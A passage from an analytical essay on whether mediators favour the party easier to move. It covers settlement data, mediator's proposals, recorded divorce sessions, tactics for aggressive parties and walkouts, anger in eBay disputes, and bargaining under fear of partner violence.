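where S is the settlement, O is the defendant's initial offer and D is the plaintiff's initial demand. A value of 0.5 means that they split the difference. Average values ran from 0.31 in cases where the plaintiff demanded less than $50,000 down to 0.21 where the demand was over $250,000.

The contractor who settles at $22,000 has a b of 0.2, close to the bottom of that range. However, the result depends on whether offers are compared by dollars or by ratio. When Schwab and Heise repeated the calculation with logarithms, which compare offers by ratio, the average b was 0.50, so the dollar figures don't by themselves show that real plaintiffs are about four times as easy to move as defendants. In the group with demands between $50,000 and $100,000, the average demand was $74,500, the average offer $9,600 and the average settlement $27,700. The plaintiffs' figure fell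 by a factor of 2.7 and the defendants' rose by a factor of 2.9.

Lawyers argue about this during mediations too. In Levy's (2024) training exercise, *Hypothetical for Mediator’s Proposal Workshop*, a plaintiff comes down from $300,000 to $150,000 while the defendant goes up from $25,000 to $50,000, and each claims to have made enormous moves. The plaintiff has moved six times as far in dollars, but both have changed their numbers by a factor of two.

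Schwab and Heise still think the dollar results favour defendants, because a defendant can change the outcome more by adjusting its offer than a plaintiff can by adjusting a demand. Neither reading isolates the mediator's contribution, because a magistrate judge or a mediator took part in every case in both studies, and Schwab and Heise had only cases that settled.

### Mediator's proposals

A mediator can favour one side's limit over the other's without pressing anyone, by choosing the number in a mediator's proposal. Klerman and Klerman report that Lisa Klerman made such a proposal in almost 90% of her cases, and that over 99% of those cases settled. Their percentages imply that roughly half of her other cases settled. This difference doesn't prove that the proposals caused the settlements, since she decided when to make one and some talks may have collapsed before she could.

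According to a passage from the study reprinted in *Private Caucuses with Mediators* (Ware, 2015), she began by discussing the strengths and weaknesses of the case with each side in private, and hours could pass before anyone mentioned a number. If the parties stalled towards the end of the day, she would often propose the figure she thought both were most likely to accept. Similarly, a template from the American Inns of Court, an association of lawyers and judges, has the mediator state that the proposed terms reflect what would probably produce an agreement and do not evaluate the merits. In *Sample Clauses* (Levy, 2024), the mediator declines to give any view of the merits.

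Choosing a number this way treats the two sides alike, but it can hurt whichever side reveals more. Suppose the mediator thinks the contractor's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $20,000 to $24,000, and the homeowner's anywhere from $22,000 to $28,000. Her best proposal is $24,000, which the contractor will certainly accept and the homeowner will accept two times out of three. If the contractor admits in caucus that $21,000 would do, anything between $21,000 and $22,000 is certain to succeed, so the admission costs the contractor at least $2,000. If the homeowner had instead admitted a limit of $27,000, the best proposal would have been anywhere from $24,000 to $27,000.

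It also encourages stubbornness beforehand. Advocate Magazine's *Mediator settlement proposals* warns that parties who expect a proposal may stop negotiating so that they are better placed when it comes, and that they often focus on the midpoint between the last demand and the last offer. If the contractor drops to $26,000 while the homeowner stays at $20,000, the midpoint falls from $25,000 to $23,000. The article therefore advises mediators to wait for a genuine impasse.

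A mediator usually gets only one chance to make a proposal. Guidance from the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2024) describes the proposal as an "end game" process that ends or at least compromises the mediator's ability to act as a neutral. Under the guidance, she should generally have no further role after reporting the result, although she may consider continuing if both parties ask. A mediator who wants a settlement therefore has good reason to propose the number both parties are most likely to accept rather than the one she thinks is fairest.

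### Customers who come back

Mediators might also go easy on whoever can hire them again. An injured plaintiff may need a mediator once in her life, while an insurer needs one every week. Scoptur, in his response to Wall and Chan-Serafin, writes that many of the mediators he has worked with used to be defence lawyers or judges, and that the defence accepts very few plaintiffs' lawyers as mediators. If so, a mediator who annoys insurers could lose a lot of work. According to *Mediation in the World of Commercial Dispute Litigation* (2020), lawyers are reluctant to try mediators who are new to them, which makes an existing relationship more valuable.

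But plaintiffs' lawyers also come back to the same mediators. When both sides have experienced lawyers, a mediator who wants future work has reason to please the lawyers on both sides, but their clients lack that protection. Honeyman noticed a similar pattern in labour disputes and elsewhere. A mediator may have to deal with the same negotiator again, and he thought this helped negotiators get deals that suited themselves at the expense of the people they represented.

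Repeat business can't be the whole explanation for settlements falling much closer to the defendant's offer in dollars. Schwab and Heise also found this pattern in settlements handled by salaried magistrate judges, who do not depend on insurers for their next case. The Klermans' finding about law firms is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If mediators favoured regular customers, we might expect firm size to matter, though a small firm can be a regular customer too.

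*Organizational mediators siding with or against the powerful party?* (1994) looked at power more directly. In this experiment, 107 personnel managers, who often mediate between colleagues, and 99 students in management training responded to a written case. The researchers varied each disputant's power, the legitimacy of their position, and their ability to punish the mediator. The study's abstract reports that the managers sided with the less powerful disputant. But they were answering a questionnaire, so taking the weaker side had no consequences for them.

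Pliability and repeat business predict different behaviour when the regular customer is also the easier one to move, such as an insurer that would rather pay than fight. The defence lawyer at CBP who objected to pressure on defendants described a mediator trying to get $100,000 from his client in a claim worth about $300,000 at most, which he thought the plaintiff would very likely lose. A mediator protecting her future income from insurers would have had little reason to do that. However, the story comes from the lawyer whose client was pressed, and there were several defendants, so the mediator may have been asking all of them to contribute.

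## Steering: what observers recorded in mediation sessions

A mediator can influence the terms of a deal without proposing a number or telling anyone to concede. She can ask several questions about one deal and none about another, until the parties are discussing only the first. The parties may not notice, so researchers who study this influence usually record sessions and work from transcripts. Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, distrusted studies based on participants' later accounts. People tend to describe their own behaviour in ways that make them look competent, and mediators also have a service to promote.

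Greatbatch and Dingwall recorded 45 sessions at a British divorce mediation service, covering 15 cases and three mediators. All the service's mediators were women and experienced social workers. The service got most of its funding from government and charity grants, so its mediators had less reason than commercial ones to please regular customers.

The researchers found that these mediators regularly favoured some outcomes over others, mostly through what they called selective facilitation. The mediators encouraged discussion of one outcome and let discussion of another drop, without openly taking sides. This differs from the ordinary chairing that every session needs. A mediator can open a session, stop people talking over each other and move them on to the next topic, and still give each side's preferred solution a proper hearing.

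### Paul and Hazel's two houses

The session that Greatbatch and Dingwall analysed most closely involved a couple they call Paul and Hazel, who had been married for about ten years and had two children under five. Hazel lived in the family home with the children. Paul, who was self-employed with an irregular income, had moved in with his sister. He wanted to sell the family home so he could buy somewhere to live, and Hazel wanted to stay. They had already agreed on custody, visits and maintenance with little help from the mediator.

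Hazel then mentioned that they owned a second house, which they rented out, and that Paul wanted to sell that too. The mediator, who had apparently not known about it, asked Paul whether he could live there. He said it had tenants, and she asked whether he could get them to leave. He said that would be difficult. She asked again, this time whether he could get the house back if he needed to live there, and he conceded that he could apply to evict the tenants.

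When she asked whether he would like to live there, Paul said he would like the house empty, but he still wanted the money from it. So the mediator changed the proposal. Each of them could take one house, and Paul could do what he liked with his. He had put the difference in value at about £20,000, and Hazel had just argued that removing the tenants would add about £15,000 to the price of the rented one. Paul objected that the family home would still be worth a lot more.

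The mediator tried to close the gap another way, wondering whether Hazel was entitled to a larger share because her father had paid off the mortgage. Hazel did not want to claim one on that basis. Paul then volunteered that, according to his solicitor, Hazel would probably get more anyway because of the children. The mediator said that one house each did seem a possible division.

She did not explore Paul's plan in the same way, although he or Hazel gave her several openings over the thirteen minutes to ask about selling both houses.

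| What came up | What the mediator did next |
|---|---|
| Hazel said Paul wanted to sell everything so that he could buy a home | Asked Paul whether he could live in the rented house |
| Paul said he needed capital because he could not afford a mortgage | Asked whether one house each would be an equal division |
| Paul complained that it all seemed to go on forever | Asked what decisions the couple had made so far |
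| Paul said he would rather have a lump sum | Said she saw no reason not to start the maintenance plan |
| Paul said he had nowhere of his own to live | Suggested trying again to recover the rented house |

The mediator also let drop an objection to her own proposal that Paul evict the tenants from the rented house and move in. Hazel had pointed out that selling the house would be complicated because the rent paid for insurance policies. The rent would also stop if Paul moved in. But when Paul brought up the insurance, the mediator went back to asking whether he could get the house back.

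Towards the end the mediator opposed the sale more openly. When Paul said he was worried about the children if Hazel could not afford to run the house, the mediator replied that he was surely not proposing "to take their home away". It would have been hard for Paul to say that he was. The mediator then asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she would try the maintenance plan while the houses remained undecided, and offered to send them both a written summary.

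The session ended without an agreement about the houses, and the mediator did not suggest another meeting. Paul said he had sometimes felt a solicitor would be better placed to deal with all this. Hazel would have preferred to keep talking.

### What the mediator was aiming for

This mediator spent most of the thirteen minutes pressing Paul, who resisted throughout, so she was not looking for the easiest concession. Her efforts helped Hazel, whom Greatbatch and Dingwall say people would normally regard as the weaker party. She was not seeking a settlement on any terms either, since she let the dispute over the houses go unresolved. The researchers concluded that she wanted Hazel and the children to stay where they were because she thought that outcome desirable. They did not consider this unethical, and they did not claim that the case would have ended differently if she had explored a sale.

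Dingwall had earlier described another session from the same project that is even harder to explain if the mediator cared only about her settlement rate. One party was about to offer terms that the other would have accepted. The mediator discouraged the offer and tried to persuade the other party to accept a different deal, which Dingwall thought was probably fairer. She pressed the husband to give up his claim to a public-housing tenancy, and pressed harder when he did not. But Greatbatch and Dingwall say such outright obstruction was unusual.

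Both conclusions depend on inferring a mediator's aims from what she said and when she kept quiet. At one point, for example, nobody said anything for two and a half seconds after Hazel finished speaking. The researchers interpret this as the mediator passing up a chance to explore the sale, but she may have been thinking.

The whole pattern also has other possible explanations. The mediator may have thought a sale was hopeless because Hazel opposed it, but Paul was just as opposed to taking the rented house, and she kept coming back to that. She may have expected a court to let the children stay in their home, and so been following her view of the law rather than her own preference. The transcript does not rule this out, and it is more plausible because Paul's solicitor had told him something similar about Hazel's share. British mediators also generally left property to the couple's lawyers,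 which might explain why she wanted to close the subject, but not why she suggested one house each.

It is also hard to tell whether Paul or Hazel was more pliable. Paul never gave up his demand for a sale, but he gave way on smaller points, such as whether he could evict the tenants. Hazel also gave way when she declined to use her father's money as an argument. Greatbatch and Dingwall did not measure how readily each of them moved. They published one case in detail and said that the pattern recurred in their recordings, but did not count how often. They wanted a larger set before drawing conclusions about how common it was.

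Kolb also saw mediators in American labour disputes act on their own views. Garcia describes two styles that Kolb identified in the early 1980s. An orchestrating mediator represents each side's position to the other. A deal-making mediator sometimes argues with the negotiators, takes positions on the issues and works towards an outcome she considers fair. As she understands it, then, her steering follows her opinion of the deal. She may still find one side easier to argue with than the other, but Kolb's distinction doesn't address this because it concerns how much a mediator intervenes.

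### Who tells the story first

The order of speaking can also influence a session, even if the mediator doesn't favour an outcome. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, studied more than 30 recorded sessions from community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts. They treated mediation as the management of competing stories. The first speaker describes what the dispute is about, and the second has to respond to it. In 24 of 30 cases, the second speaker only refuted or denied the first speaker's story. Cobb and Rifkin inferred that much of the time one party never establishes their own legitimacy.

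The contractor, who is claiming money, would probably speak first and describe an unpaid bill. The homeowner might then say that the tiles were badly laid. Coming second, this sounds like an excuse for not paying, whereas if the homeowner had spoken first, the contractor would have had to answer a complaint about poor work. If the first story shapes the agreement, the two will spend the afternoon discussing how much the homeowner will pay and when, and hardly discuss who should fix the tiles.

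On this account, the contractor has the advantage despite being the party more likely to concede. The speaking order depends on who brought the case or whom the mediator happens to ask first, and neither has much to do with who will concede.

However, the 24 out of 30 figure describes how people replied, not what they agreed to. Some second speakers may have denied the first story because it was false. People who bring complaints may also have better cases on average, in which case agreements would tend to resemble their stories even if they spoke second. A programme could test whether speaking order affects agreements by choosing the first speaker at random and comparing the outcomes.

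Mediators usually enforce the order of speaking by asking the parties not to interrupt. *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing*, an earlier conversation analysis by Garcia, examined how this affects arguments. Conversation analysts study recordings turn by turn, including pauses and interruptions, to see how each remark affects the next. Garcia videotaped all nine hearings that a California county programme held over six months in 1987 as an alternative to small claims court. She argued that the way mediators organise a hearing minimises arguments.

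A training video that Garcia describes in her later book shows how this works. The mediators asked a manager and his supervisor not to interrupt, and to write down anything they wanted to answer. When one of them accused the other directly, the other denied it at once and they began to argue. A mediator stopped the argument by asking a question. If the second person had waited and then answered the mediator, the two would not have had a quick exchange that could escalate. The drawback of waiting is that an accusation can stand unanswered for several minutes while the mediator forms an impression of the case.

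Mediators control the discussion more in some settings than in others. Garcia found that divorcing couples had more freedom to direct the discussion than people in small claims mediation did. Couples also argue despite the format, and Greatbatch and Dingwall (1997) studied those arguments in *Argumentative Talk in Divorce Mediation Sessions*. None of this shows that the format's rules work against the party that is easier to move. The rules may even help a quiet contractor by stopping the homeowner from shouting over them.

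A mediator who gives the quieter party more help risks appearing biased. *Disputing Neutrality* examines a session in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias. The mediator may have prompted the accusation through ordinary techniques, such as summarising people's stories, representing their positions and dealing with their emotions. These can look like favouritism if she uses them more for one side. But if one person explains things clearly and the other cannot, helping them equally leaves that difference in place. What looks like bias on a recording may therefore be an attempt to reduce that difference.

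### What mediators say about their own power

In *Mediator Settlement Strategies*, Silbey and Merry (1986) studied how mediators make up for being unable to impose an outcome. They observed more than 40 mediators in 175 sessions, far more than the studies of recordings covered. The sessions came from a court programme, a community project and a programme for family conflicts involving adolescents.

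They grouped what mediators did to get settlements into four strategies:

- presenting themselves and the programme as having authority
- controlling how the session ran
- controlling which issues the parties discussed
- appealing to commitments and feelings that favoured settling

Selective facilitation belongs mostly under the third category. In the first, a mediator who opens by explaining how experienced she is, or how well the programme works, makes it harder to disagree with her later, even though she has not yet taken a side.

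Mediators combined these strategies differently, and Silbey and Merry placed the mediators on a range from bargaining to therapy. At the bargaining end, the parties negotiated with the court in mind, so legal expectations could help steer them. At the therapeutic end, the mediator got people to explore and express their feelings. Mediators at both ends wanted a settlement, but we can't tell from the four strategies which party they found easier to influence.

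Cobb and Rifkin also interviewed 15 mediators, who explained neutrality in terms of justice, power and people's hidden interests. Several said neutrality was related to empowering the parties, but when asked what that meant, they returned to the same ideas. They also thought mediation needed some standard of fairness, though they could not say what it was. Parties will find it difficult to argue with a standard that their mediator cannot state.

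For *Through the Looking Glass* (2005), Hanycz interviewed a random sample of mediators from the roster of Ontario's compulsory mediation programme for civil cases. Hanycz concluded that the mediators had far more power than the disputants or their lawyers. The programme existed to make the courts faster and cheaper, and Hanycz argued that this gave mediators an interest in settling cases even when settlement was not best for the parties. Parties normally had to mediate within 90 days of the first defence, when an injured plaintiff might not yet know how serious the injury was.

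That plaintiff has a good reason to wait, whether or not they are easy to persuade. A mediator who wants a settlement that day would have to overcome that reason. The interviews give grounds to think she might want to, but they cannot establish how she would do it. Hanycz acknowledged that observation would be the best way to find out exactly what happens in a session, but was more interested in how mediators saw their work.

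### Nader and coercive harmony

The anthropologist Laura Nader made a broader criticism, which applies even when a mediator favours neither side. She objected to pressure on people to limit their disputes, which she called "coercive harmony". Davidheiser (2006), in *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Mediators treat disputing as bad and agreement as good, and in Nader's view this can lead weaker parties to compromise on legitimate grievances or drop them. She saw the growth of mediation as a reaction against the 1960s movements for legal rights and access to the courts. Bush and Folger cite a similar view from the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who connected the interest in mediation to a political drive against the welfare state.

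By Nader's argument, even a mediator who presses both sides equally could do harm. Suppose a landlord owes a tenant a $2,000 deposit and has no excuse for keeping it. If they settle at $1,000, the landlord has gained $1,000 by refusing to pay. An observer who counted how often the mediator pressed each side would find nothing wrong.

One finding from the Massachusetts recordings supports part of Nader's case. Cobb reports in *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* that stories of violence turned from matters of rights into matters of need in 80% of the sessions where they came up. But Nader and her fellow critics also make a more specific claim. Kandel summarises it as the risk that a weaker parent without a lawyer will be manipulated into concessions on custody by the other parent and by an even more powerful mediator. Greatbatch and Dingwall confirm that a mediator can have that kind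 of influence, which the mediator in their published case used in favour of the mother.

Davidheiser's reply draws on two and a half years of fieldwork in The Gambia, where people often ask someone they know to mediate. In one study, he observed 33 marital cases. Mediators told wives to be patient more often than they told husbands, as Nader would have expected. Yet wives often asked for the mediation themselves, and some received money, household goods or a promise that their husbands would behave differently.

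The mediators could also be hard on husbands. Among the Manjago, relatives of both spouses commonly meet to settle a marital dispute, and the mediators found the husband at fault in 67% of the cases Davidheiser observed. In another case, the mediator was a friend who had been helping the husband with money, and he threatened to stop unless the husband treated his wife better. Few mediators in an American court programme could make such a threat. Husbands usually had more power than their wives in these communities, so this pressure fell on the more powerful spouse, as the wives had intended when they chose their husbands' friends to mediate.

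Davidheiser also argues that women would not turn to mediation if they did not expect to benefit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many Gambians could not easily reach a court, and a woman might choose a mediator who tells her to be patient over no help. His other evidence shows that mediation can work for the weaker side, but not how often it does. Even a mediator who blames the husband may ask the wife to forgive him.

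These mediators appealed openly to religion, custom and people's rights, and to many Gambians neutrality meant holding both parties to the same rules. Drawing on a study of community mediation, Mulcahy (2001) argued in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* that insisting on neutrality might make existing inequalities worse. Greatbatch and Dingwall objected to pressure that the parties could not see and to mediators choosing goals without being accountable to anyone, but not to mediators having goals. By that test, Paul's mediator could have told him at the start that she thought children should stay in their home.

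### How mediators appear neutral

Paul would have found it hard to accuse her of bias. She put her ideas to him as questions and possibilities, and phrased even her remark about the children's home as a summary of his own position. If he had objected, she could have said that she was only checking what he meant. Greatbatch and Dingwall note that researchers had found speakers in other settings, such as news interviews, avoiding open opinions in similar ways.

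This makes steering difficult to prove. A neutral mediator and a partisan one might both ask whether Paul could live in the rented house. The difference appears only over a longer stretch of talk, when one of them never asks about the sale. An analyst then has to judge whether she avoided the subject or had no good opportunity to raise it. That judgment would be more convincing if other analysts reached it independently, without knowing which outcome the first analyst thought she favoured.

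To find out whether mediators steer the pliable party in particular, researchers would also have to record how readily each side gave ground early on, then count whose proposals the mediator developed afterwards. They would need to analyze separately the sessions in which the pliable party also told its story first or had the law on its side.

Recent conversation analysis has focused on other parts of mediation. *Narratives in the Wild* (Stokoe, 2026) describes research on how to engage potential clients in community mediation in the United Kingdom. People have to agree to mediate before anyone can steer them, and many are reluctant. The recordings that show steering most clearly are still those from the 1980s, when the mediator and both parties sat in one room, so Paul could hear what the mediator said to Hazel, as he could not have in a caucus.

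## Accommodation: how practitioners handle aggressive parties and threats to walk out

The other half of the suspicion about mediators is that they give way to whoever shouts or threatens to leave. Accommodation means giving an assertive party something because of its anger or its threats. If the homeowner starts shouting, the mediator might offer:

- attention and calm, such as hearing a complaint out without arguing
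- procedural favours, such as speaking first, a separate room or extra time
- better terms, such as a lower price

Only better terms for the homeowner take money directly from the contractor. Listening to the homeowner just makes the contractor wait. Procedural favours are usually harmless too, but they can affect the price. If the homeowner's anger earns two hours alone with the mediator, the mediator will hear a lot about the bad tiles before next seeing the contractor, who will have spent that time worrying that there will be no deal.

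### Eddy and Lomax's method

Bill Eddy and Michael Lomax developed a method for such cases, designed for "high-conflict people". Eddy is a lawyer, therapist and mediator who co-founded a training firm called the High Conflict Institute. He describes high-conflict people as those who blame others, think in all-or-nothing terms and cannot see their own part in their problems. Eddy (2012) adds in *New Ways For Mediation®* that mediators don't need to work out whether someone has such a personality, and that telling people they do may harm them.

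The mediator begins by showing empathy, attention and respect. A sample statement in Eddy's (2026) slides starts "I understand these are big decisions in your lives" and then promises full attention. High Conflict Institute's *Calming Upset People with EAR* argues that you lose nothing by doing this, and that you can still set limits and give bad news. That seems right, since the homeowner can feel heard without the contractor giving up any money.

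The rest of the method is tightly structured. *12 Paradigm Shifts of High Conflict Mediation* (Eddy, 2021) tells mediators to ignore most insults and to skip opening statements, because an angry party will use theirs to attack the other party. The parties write the agenda and decide who goes first. One party makes a proposal, and the other asks questions about it and then answers "yes", "no" or "I'll think about it". Anyone who says no has to make a counterproposal. When a party brings up the past, the mediator reminds them that they are there to decide what happens next.

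Most of this restrains the homeowner, who cannot open with a tirade or just keep refusing. But a party who refuses a proposal only has to make another one, which need not include a concession. Suppose the contractor proposes $28,000, and the homeowner rejects that and proposes $20,000. The contractor rejects that and counters with $26,000. If the homeowner then repeats $20,000, both have followed the rule, but only the contractor has moved. Eddy's remedy is for the mediator to tell them what seems to matter most to each side, which may help if the homeowner cares about something besides the price.

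Avoiding discussion of the past can also hurt the calmer party. The contractor's best argument may be that the homeowner chose those tiles and approved the work, but under Eddy's method, the mediator tells a party who wants to answer an accusation that there is no need to defend themselves in mediation. A reasonable party who is owed an apology will probably not get one either, because Eddy thinks high-conflict people apologise so rarely that asking is a waste of time.

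On the other hand, he has the mediator explain the legal standards before anyone makes a proposal. In his example, a spouse who hears that the law divides retirement benefits earned during the marriage becomes slightly less likely to demand all of them. That helps the other spouse without them having to argue.

Eddy also warns against pressuring parties to agree. High-conflict people who feel pushed often try to overturn the deal later and claim undue pressure. Eddy also tells mediators to let go of the outcome. They run the process, and the parties decide whether to settle, even though such cases can take two or three times as long as others. A mediator who cares about her settlement rate could easily follow the first piece of advice without the second. She would then have a reason to go easy on the homeowner and seek the remaining concessions only from the contractor, who will keep to whatever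 they sign.

### When someone gets up to leave

Advocate Magazine's *Mediation impasse* notes that threatening to break off talks works especially well when one party needs the deal more than the other. The contractor, who needs cash, is vulnerable to such a threat whatever the mediator does, but the mediator may strengthen it by passing it on. Fingerman's *Managing anger in mediation* (2017) says that lawyers often display anger on purpose, expecting the mediator to convey it to the other side. If the mediator tells the contractor that the homeowner is furious and about to leave, she may be pressing the contractor without meaning to.

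The mediator could instead press the person threatening to leave. In Attorney at Law Magazine's *9 Tips for Dealing With the Bully in Mediation*, Amy Lieberman, who mediates employment and business disputes, describes a class action defendant who made a token offer and then began packing up, complaining that he had already spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers. Lieberman met him alone, put her hands on his upper arms and told him to listen. She said that he would spend two or three times as much if the case went on, and that his main legal argument was certain to fail. He was free to leave, she told him, but if he wanted a settlement she needed an offer of $100,000. He made the offer and stormed out, and the case settled over the next few weeks.

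Another defendant in her article offered $400,000 against a demand for $5 million, then left without a word while she was with the plaintiffs. When she phoned, he was on his way to the airport and said he had only come to state his number. The case took another year and a second mediation to settle.

To tell a bluff from a real exit, Lieberman advises asking whether the person wants control or is just trying to shift expectations about the price, though she does not claim to have a reliable method. Her two stories suggest another clue. The man who was bluffing announced that he was going and stayed to argue, since someone who wants a threat to work has to wait for the answer, while the man who had finished bargaining just left. But people also announce real departures. In Civil Rights Mediation's *Did a party ever threaten to walk out of a mediation?*, a collection of interviews, one mediator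 recalls a Latino group in Fresno who said "To hell with it" and left. He asked them why and suggested working through it, but he and his colleague eventually walked away too.

Lieberman recommends that a lawyer who may be facing a bluff tell the other side, through the mediator, that its behaviour is extreme but that a reasonable offer is coming. If the response to that offer is no good, the lawyer leaves. This stops the calmer side from staying too long, but it also requires that side to make the next offer. If the homeowner was bluffing, the contractor has made a concession to find out.

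Pollack, in *When a Bully Refuses to Dance!*, describes an easier way to test an ultimatum. In a car accident case she mediated, the plaintiff's lawyer was rude and presented her opening demand as take it or leave it. The insurer refused to bid against itself and said only that it would consider a lower figure. The lawyer stayed, asked to meet the defence and lowered her demand. After Pollack had her explain how she had calculated the new figure, she accepted even less. Despite her assertive manner, she was the one willing to move. Pollack advises against giving in to people who behave like this. However, refusing to make an offer is easier for an insurer than for a contractor with bills to pay.

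A mediator can also threaten to end the talks. A family mediator writing for Understanding in Conflict describes a case in which a belligerent husband refused to pay support for his teenage son, and his wife became quieter as he got louder. Listening to both of them and agreeing on new ground rules had not helped. The mediator stood by the door and asked them both to leave. The husband was so surprised that his attitude changed at once, and they settled after one more full session. Asking them to leave risked the wife's interests as well as the husband's, since she needed the money for the boy, and the risk would have been greater if she had been afraid of violence.

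Practitioners disagree about how much threatening to walk out helps the person who does it. In Attorney at Law Magazine's *Games People Play in Mediation*, Lieberman writes that packing up sometimes makes the other side get serious, but that sometimes the person leaves before finding out that the other side had more money to offer. Ross, in *Annoy the Mediator at Your Own Risk*, lists threatening to end a video session among the things lawyers should not do.

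Practitioners also disagree about whether to go after someone who leaves. In Divorced Girl Smiling's *Getting Divorced*, a professional who sometimes works as a neutral tends not to follow, partly because it would mean abandoning the person who stayed. Some of the civil rights mediators were more active. After a school superintendent and a group of parents had both walked out, Efrain Martinez got them back by having each side listen to the other for fifteen minutes. Both sides received the same procedural favour, and neither lost anything by it.

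Ozell Sutton went much further when Black police officers threatened to walk out of a mediation. He took them into a separate room from their white colleagues, blocked the door and promised that he personally would pursue their interests. He acknowledged that mediators rarely appeal to their own background as he did. A mediator who keeps such a promise may end up favouring one side's terms, even if that side has the better grievance.

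### Who makes the last concession

*Mediation in the World of Commercial Dispute Litigation* draws on interviews with 43 litigators, 19 mediators and 10 people who manage claims for insurers and other large institutions. Some of the mediators said that reasonable demands often get an overly competitive response, or in their words, "no good deed goes unpunished", and they blamed the opposing negotiators for this. No mediator quoted in the article admits to asking the reasonable side for the last concession, but this is weak evidence that they don't do it, since many of those interviewed complained about people who mediate with no intention of settling, and none of them admitted having done so.

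Wolters Kluwer's *‘TAKE THIS!’*, the account of the mediator who privately backed a discrimination plaintiff's figure, comes closest to admitting accommodation. The mediator accommodated the plaintiff with better terms, but the employer who paid for them had not been the side giving way.

Guidance that warns mediators about this tends to do so indirectly. Wolters Kluwer's *Practical Tips for Mediators* says that mediators are tempted late in the day to grab any remotely realistic proposal and carry it to the other side. Realistic proposals are more likely to come from the reasonable party, so a mediator who does this will often start the final round from the contractor's number rather than the homeowner's. The post recommends first asking the person who made the proposal hard questions, such as whether they could live with the deal "without it rankling". The questions are meant to prevent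 people from backing out, but they might also help a contractor who has conceded too much to realise it.

Stephen Thom, another of the civil rights mediators, was more direct. He said he might talk privately with the side that had conceded less, point out that the others had given up a lot more, and ask whether it would meet them halfway. But he thought it was better if the parties heard this from each other.

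Mediators who depend on repeat business may avoid such conversations, and the interview study suggests that some do not challenge lawyers who try to control the process. But the litigators in that study wanted mediators who could control "bully" attorneys. Some senior mediators also still got plenty of work even though they no longer cared what lawyers thought of them. Fingerman says that when people ask him to recommend a lawyer, he tends to name those he has seen stay calm.

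Calm negotiators are not always easy to move either. A defence lawyer in the study described an insurance adjuster who plans the bargaining before each mediation, ignores threats from the plaintiff's lawyer and gets terrific results.

### Anger in eBay disputes

Nearly all of this advice rests on experience. In *10 Paradigm Shifts of High Conflict Mediation*, Eddy (2017) writes that he learned most of it from the failure of traditional approaches. He has since claimed that high-conflict cases can settle "most of the time", but he gives no figures and no comparison with similar cases that mediators handled differently. Mediators chose which stories about walkouts to tell, and most of those stories end in a settlement.

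Friedman, Anderson and colleagues tested the effects of anger more carefully in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (2004). They studied 355 disputes between eBay users who had asked SquareTrade, an online dispute company, for a mediator. Of these, 42% settled. The researchers used software to measure the percentage of angry words, such as "hate", in what each side wrote before the mediator got involved. Two assistants also judged whether each side had shown any willingness to resolve the dispute, for example by suggesting a refund.

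When the person who filed the complaint wrote angrily, the respondent tended to reply angrily, and the dispute was less likely to settle. Only 4% of filers and 15% of respondents seemed willing to resolve things, but their disputes settled more often. Both results fit Eddy's advice to drop opening statements and ask for proposals. Friedman and colleagues suggested that websites might withhold the first comments or let a mediator filter them. But the correlations with settlement were only about 0.1, and people who suggest a refund may simply be keener to settle.

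The effect of anger depended on the respondent's reputation. On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other publicly, and a trader with many bad ratings could lose business. For a respondent with a spotless record, the researchers' coefficients imply that each additional angry word per hundred cut the odds of settlement by about 60%. For one with roughly one negative or neutral rating for every seven positive ones, anger made no statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected a stronger result, in which anger made settlement more likely when the respondent already had a bad reputation and could not risk another poor rating.

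Friedman and colleagues offer another explanation: people with bad reputations may have known they were partly to blame. Respondents with worse reputations were also less likely to settle overall, which is odd if they were desperate for a deal. The researchers recorded whether a dispute settled but not the terms, so if a frightened seller refunded more than they owed, the data would show only a settlement.

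Results from negotiation experiments on anger are mixed. Friedman and colleagues cite work in which an angry negotiator frightened opponents and got larger concessions from them. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) describe abundant evidence that anger provokes anger and hostility in return. Perhaps people answer back unless they have too much to lose by it, in which case they give in.

If the eBay pattern holds in other disputes, a mediator who wants settlements has a strong reason to calm a party who is shouting at someone able to walk away. She has much less reason to do so when the target, like the contractor, has too much to lose by leaving.

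## Fear: mediation where one partner has been violent

The contractor has bills to pay and cannot afford to walk out, whereas a person whose partner has been violent may be afraid of what the partner will do if they refuse. Family mediators often meet such people. *Intimate Partner Violence and Custody Decisions* (Holtzworth-Munroe and Beck, 2021) states that more than half of the separating parents whom family courts refer to mediation report violence between them.

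Fear is the hardest case for self-determination because the mediator can do everything right and one party may still not agree freely. Suppose Ruth and Karl are dividing the value of their house. Ruth thinks a court would leave her with $40,000 after costs, so in an ordinary dispute she would refuse anything less. But Karl has told her she will regret making trouble. If she would give up $15,000 to avoid what she expects him to do, her reservation point drops to $25,000. He offers $26,000, and she accepts within ten minutes.

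The mediator sees Ruth concede quickly and may think Ruth is pliable, or just reasonable. In Carnevale's model, a mediator who sees plenty of common ground has no reason to press, and this mediator has not pressed anybody. A researcher who counted her pressing remarks would find nothing wrong with the session. But Karl had pressured Ruth before the session began. NJEP's *Mediation*, from a course on partner violence for judges, warns that a victim may give in to an abuser's demands for fear of retaliation.

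Confidential procedures protect Ruth less than they would protect the contractor. Suppose the mediator makes a confidential proposal of $35,000. If Karl accepts and the mediator then reports no deal, Karl knows that Ruth refused.

### Coercive control and screening

Different forms of violence between partners affect consent differently. *Abused Mothers' Safety Concerns and Court Mediators' Custody Recommendations* (Rivera, Zeoli and Sullivan, 2012) defines partner abuse as a pattern of coercive control. The abuser may rely mainly on psychological, sexual or economic abuse, backed by one or more frightening assaults or a credible threat. Isolated violence lacks that pattern. For example, a couple may have had one fight in which somebody threw a plate, but neither lives in fear of the other.

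The number of assaults is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can bargain freely. A wife whose husband shoved her once, years ago, may still bargain hard with him over money. Another wife may have been hit just as rarely, but her husband controls her money and decides whom she sees. Rivera and colleagues point out that a look or a harmless-sounding word from such a husband can be a threat that an outsider would miss. Isolated violence can still be dangerous, so a mediator needs to know about both the violence and the control.

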